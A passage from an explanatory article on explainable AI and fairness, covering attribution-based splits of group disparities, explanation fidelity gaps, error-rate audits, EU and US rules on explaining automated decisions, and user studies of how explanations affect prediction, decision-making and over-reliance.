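| Lives in the north | 0.8 | 0.2 | +12 |
| Income (£1,000s) | 32 | 30 | +2 |
| Years in current job | 4 | 7 | −6 |
| Ethnicity | not used | not used | 0 |
| Score | 56 | 48 | +8 |

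The postcode alone would produce a 12-point gap, but group B's longer time in work offsets half of it. If group B averaged 11 years in the job instead of 7, that feature would contribute −14 and the gap would vanish, although the postcode would still put the group at a 12-point disadvantage. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) warns that a gap of zero can conceal large differences that cancel out.

Equal contributions across groups can also be misleading. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that demographic parity neither implies nor follows from each feature's attributions being independent of group membership. To see how parity can fail despite this independence, suppose a bank's score adds 1 for savings and 1 for a permanent job, and subtracts 1 for each that an applicant lacks. In group A, half the people have both and half have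 neither. In group B, half have only savings and half have only a permanent job. Each feature's attributions are +1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half, and both groups have an average score of 0. But if the bank lends to anyone who scores 1 or more, it accepts half of group A and nobody from group B.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) says that Lundberg's original proposal for splitting the gap, a 2020 workshop paper, compared only averages. The 2023 paper proposes comparing the distributions of attributions in the two groups instead. In the savings example, this would reveal the difference if the comparison treated each person's two attributions as a pair, because they always match in group A and never match in group B.

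None of these splits identifies a cause. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) argues that dividing a disparity among features ignores how the features affect one another. If jobs in the south of the city pay less, part of the 2 points attributed to income is an effect of where people live. The split also can't show whether the bank should count income at all, or whether past discrimination by employers produced the difference in income. Its narrower practical use is to show a developer that the postcode is the feature to investigate.

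### Race in medical images

A neural network can detect group membership from images even when nobody has recorded it as a feature. In *Reading Race* (2021), networks detected patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which clinical experts can't do, and they still performed well on X-rays from other datasets. Networks also detected race from mammograms, chest CT scans, and X-rays of the limbs and neck. Even a model trained to re-identify patients could be used to detect race, with AUCs between 0.83 and 0.90.

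This is strong evidence that the images contain the information, but a diagnostic network might not use it. As with the tag in the TCAV example, a classifier may be able to detect information in a network's activations even if that information has no effect on the network's output.

A heatmap is a poor way to find out whether a diagnostic network is responding to a patient's race. If the signal is spread over the whole image, as brightness is, no region will stand out. If the heatmap does highlight part of a lung, a radiologist who can't see any sign of race there can't tell whether the network responded to race or to disease. Comparing the network's diagnostic errors between groups is more informative, because it shows whether patients in one group are worse off without anyone having to locate the signal.

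### Explanations that fit some groups less well

Explanations can be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) tested this on real tabular datasets with local surrogates, such as LIME, and global surrogates, which imitate the model across all inputs. It measured fidelity, or how closely the surrogate's predictions match the model's. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was often significantly below the overall average, by up to 21%.

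An average can hide such a gap. If a surrogate agrees with the model for 95% of 900 people in a majority group and 75% of 100 people in a minority group, its overall fidelity is 93%. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) describes two measures that reveal the gap. The first is the largest amount by which any group's fidelity falls below the average, here 93 − 75 = 18 percentage points. The second is the average difference in fidelity between groups, here 20 points.

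According to "The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias", the gap arises partly because explanations can use information about group membership indirectly. The 21% is the largest shortfall the paper found, not the typical one. The finding concerns surrogates. Additive models and short rule lists have no such gap, although they can still make more errors for one group.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) extends the comparison to other properties. It averages each measure of quality within each group and tests whether the difference is significant. If explanations are less consistent for one group, a doctor might use them much more often to make decisions about the other group. A difference in sparsity (how few features an explanation includes) isn't necessarily a problem.

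People can also make post-hoc explanations that conceal discrimination, so an explanation supplied by the company under investigation is weak evidence that its model is fair.

### Auditing the errors directly

An audit of error rates doesn't need an explanation. It compares a model's decisions with the correct outcomes, separately for each group. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 applicants would repay a loan and 100 would not:

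| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but refused | 10 | 30 |
| Would not repay, but accepted | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but its errors mostly favour applicants in group A and mostly harm those in group B. A creditworthy person in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in group A. Heatmaps or Shapley values for individual applicants would not show this disparity, because it exists only across many people. An auditor can find the disparity even if the model is secret.

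But the audit depends on the quality of its outcome data. A bank seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the "correct" answers are prejudiced ratings, like the ratings of job candidates in Suresh and Guttag's example, a model that copies them will appear to make few errors for either group, so the auditor has to question the labels too.

An audit is the right tool for establishing whether a disparity exists and how large it is. Explanations are useful afterwards, when a developer wants to know which features produce the disparity, and necessary when someone wants reasons for an individual decision. The developer has to repeat the audit after any repair, because removing the postcode, for example, may lead the model to rely on another proxy. Similarly, correcting loudness in the TORGO recordings left other cues that worked equally well.

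Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group, which often means handling sensitive data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, widened the legal basis for this. That basis previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. Now companies that deploy those systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems, may also exceptionally process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. The new provision does not require these newly covered companies to look for bias.

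### What European law requires

The leading European ruling on explanations arose after an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, summarises what Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

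Article 86 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR often comes first.

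The July amendment postponed many duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86. It also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which may cause disputes about how far people can rely on the right in Article 86 before then.

The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations should let people recognise violations of their rights, including discrimination, and complain about them. This aim is reasonable, but an explanation of one decision can only partly achieve it. An applicant in the south of the city might learn that her postcode counted against her, but not that 80% of her ethnic group lives there or how often the bank refuses its other members.

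### What American credit law requires

American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

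For credit scores, the commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These are attributions with different baselines, and they can give different main reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 8 for time in the job. If people who just passed average 30 and 12, income is the main reason, with a shortfall of 10 against 4. If all applicants average 24 and 16, time in the job is the main reason, with a shortfall of 8 against 4. Both answers are acceptable, but they would point the applicant to different changes.

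A lender could accurately list postcode as a reason for every refusal and still disadvantage one ethnic group. Disparate-impact claims challenge policies that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group without a legitimate justification. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) declared in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main American law against discrimination in lending, doesn't authorise such claims. The Supreme Court has allowed them under the housing and employment laws but has never decided whether this Act does. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that the rule takes effect on 21 July 2026 and that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau. Lenders must still tell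 each refused applicant the reasons, but under the Bureau's reading, a policy's unequal effects alone no longer breach the Act.

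## Whether explanations help the people who use them

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. Developers may want explanations to help them find faults in a model, doctors may want to make better decisions with the model's help or judge when to trust it, and scientists may want to learn about the data. An explanation can serve one of these goals and fail at another, so its usefulness needs to be tested separately for each goal.

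### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input, even when that output is wrong. Researchers call this simulatability, and it matters most for finding faults.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether a VGG-16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers, and half also saw relevance-propagation heatmaps for these examples. Those with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The heatmaps helped people notice features the network used, but did little to help them predict its answers for new photographs.

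*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test with 1,150 people. Participants studied pictures with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers to new pictures without heatmaps. Heatmaps on the new pictures could have given the answers away. The three tasks used a husky-or-wolf model that relied on the background, a model that classified leaves, which is hard for non-experts, and a set of ImageNet pictures, half of which the model had misclassified. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last of three sessions.

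| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Maps unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Heatmaps helped people a lot when the model relied on the background, and somewhat with the leaves, where people had to learn an unfamiliar strategy from the model. They made no clear difference on ImageNet. Each condition had only about 30 people, so gaps of a few points mean little. Colin and colleagues also found that a method's faithfulness scores did not predict how useful its heatmaps were. Heatmaps tended to fail when they were complex or when people could not tell which feature in the highlighted area mattered.

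The kind of data also affects whether explanations help. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tables. LIME clearly helped people predict a model's outputs on tables, and a prototype method helped them predict how the model's outputs would change when its inputs changed. The other combinations of method, data and task showed no clear benefit, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

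Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of the participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanations, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation helped.

### Deciding with a model's help

To measure what an explanation adds to a decision, researchers have to compare people who see only a prediction with people who also see an explanation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), predictions generally made people more accurate, but the evidence that adding explanations helped further was inconclusive. Without the prediction-only group, the researchers might have credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

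*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) studied people who check a model's alerts, as fraud analysts do. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to predict that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first saw the person's details and the model's confidence, then answered again with SHAP values added. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them. A statistical test indicated that any difference was smaller than five percentage points, but it treated the 978 answers as independent even though each student had given about ten.

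A second experiment, with 57 people and 13 features instead of five, found no significant benefit either. SHAP values did change what people considered. When judging one prediction about a pupil's mathematics grade, 11 of the 29 people with SHAP values mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 without. The participants were mostly students, so the study can't show whether experienced analysts would benefit.

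Experts have had similar results on a different task. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

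*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. AI predictions with explanations improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with predictions alone. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these are gains of 5.2 and 0.9 points.

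Even the smaller figure may be too high. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not statistically significant. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples did not differ significantly in how much they helped. This is good evidence that the average benefit is small, but it covers only accuracy while people can see the explanation. Haag left out studies where people saw explanations after a task and could use what they learned in the next one.

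People given explanations may work better with AI if they also learn the correct answers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review, comparing people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. When people had explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they also learned the correct answer after each case, it did better by 0.30, although the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

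Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help the combination only when such feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. Their evidence is too weak to support "only", because just 10 of the 74 studies included feedback and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. Feedback is also often missing in practice, for example when a loan is refused.

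### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers record how often people override wrong advice, along with how often they follow right advice. A common summary combines the two:

appropriate reliance = (right advice followed + wrong advice overridden) / all cases

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people follow 64 of the 80 right answers and override 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they rely on the model appropriately in 74% of cases. With explanations, they follow 72 and override 6, which raises appropriate reliance to 78%. But they also accept 14 wrong answers instead of 10, so the explanations have made things worse if accepting a wrong answer is the more dangerous mistake.

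A study that uses only correct advice can't detect this problem. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made people more accurate, but the advice was correct in every case, so the improvement could have come from better judgement or from a greater willingness to agree.

In a randomised experiment that *JAMA* published in 2023, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a systematically biased model, which included wrong advice. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

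| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from biased predictions by about 2 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave about 4 points of harm.

The explanations showed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. One possible reason the clinicians' accuracy did not recover is that they had to diagnose a patient and saw only three biased predictions each, whereas participants in the husky experiment had been asked to work out how a model behaved.

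Explanations in words can increase over-reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw predictions with language-model explanations of varying persuasiveness. Their average accuracy did not improve, and they took longer to decide. They also relied more on the predictions, and this increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

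*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in words raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. The paper found no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice.

Explanations may also help people adjust their confidence. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested this with people diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, average confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. When it was right, average confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. Both differences favor explanations, but the standard errors were large.

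A stronger positive result comes from explaining a model's general logic in advance. In the two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions for rewards and could delegate any task to an AI. Those who first saw an explanation of how the AI generally made predictions became better at judging their own ability and, as a result, delegated more often and more effectively. Most of the other trials gave a local explanation for each case, so their weak results may not apply to global explanations.

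Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### Learning about the data

People learn little from an explanation if they can't read the input it refers to. Samek and colleagues trained a network to classify speakers as male or female from recordings of spoken digits. Its input was the raw waveform, a list of 8,000 measurements of the sound. Heatmaps showed that the network relied mainly on the outer edge of the waveform, which told the researchers little about the voices.

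They then converted the recordings into spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is at each moment, and trained an image network on them. The heatmaps now highlighted the lowest fundamental frequencies for male speakers and the harmonics just above them for female speakers, which agrees with earlier research on voices. Test accuracy rose from 91.74% to 95.87%.

Making the input readable therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but it may not have caused the increase. The researchers also changed the network, and the waveform model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across four test groups of only six speakers each. They judged the heatmaps themselves and did not test whether other people learned more from the spectrograms. Samek and colleagues suggest that developers who can't change the input divide the signal into meaningful phases, as doctors do with heartbeats,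 and calculate the relevance of each phase.

A single number per feature can also hide how features interact. Samek and colleagues describe a model of mortality risk trained on data from 14,407 people. Ordinary SHAP values showed that risk rises with age. SHAP interaction values showed that sex changes this effect, with the predicted risk slightly higher for women at young ages and much higher for men at about 60. Such patterns can suggest questions for medical research, but they describe the model and its data and don't establish what causes deaths.

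### The argument for putting foundations first

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what explanations are for and how to tell whether they work. They want each paper to define its goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, describe a real use, and test the method with the people who would use it. Automated scores could sometimes replace these user tests, but only after researchers show that the scores predict how well people perform the task.

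To find out what researchers currently do, they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three large machine-learning conferences. It found that 77% proposed new methods and 56% tested faithfulness, but only 11% included user studies. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22, which is too small a sample to pin down the error rate. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the 11% doesn't describe the whole field. (The paper dates the sample to 2023 and 2024, but its results include a 2025 conference.)

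They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations. Of these, 44.1% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Yet 76.5% said the methods had helped at least moderately. The sample is small, 70.6% of it came from universities, and people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer. The high approval is also hard to interpret because so many respondents said they had not known how to check the explanations' quality.

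One objection the paper considers is that many current methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them and try new ones before building theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations can consist of clear goals and tests for future methods, and need not be theorems about today's. Another objection is that developing methods brings useful results sooner. They answer that neglecting foundations is short-sighted, but offer little evidence that the slower approach would be worthwhile.

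Their best reply answers the objection that researchers could reach agreement by experimenting with methods, as they did in deep learning, where working systems came before theory. Deep-learning researchers could see whether a new method made better predictions, but explainability has no measure of progress that clear. Colin and colleagues' test could provide one for a specific purpose, because it measures how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour.
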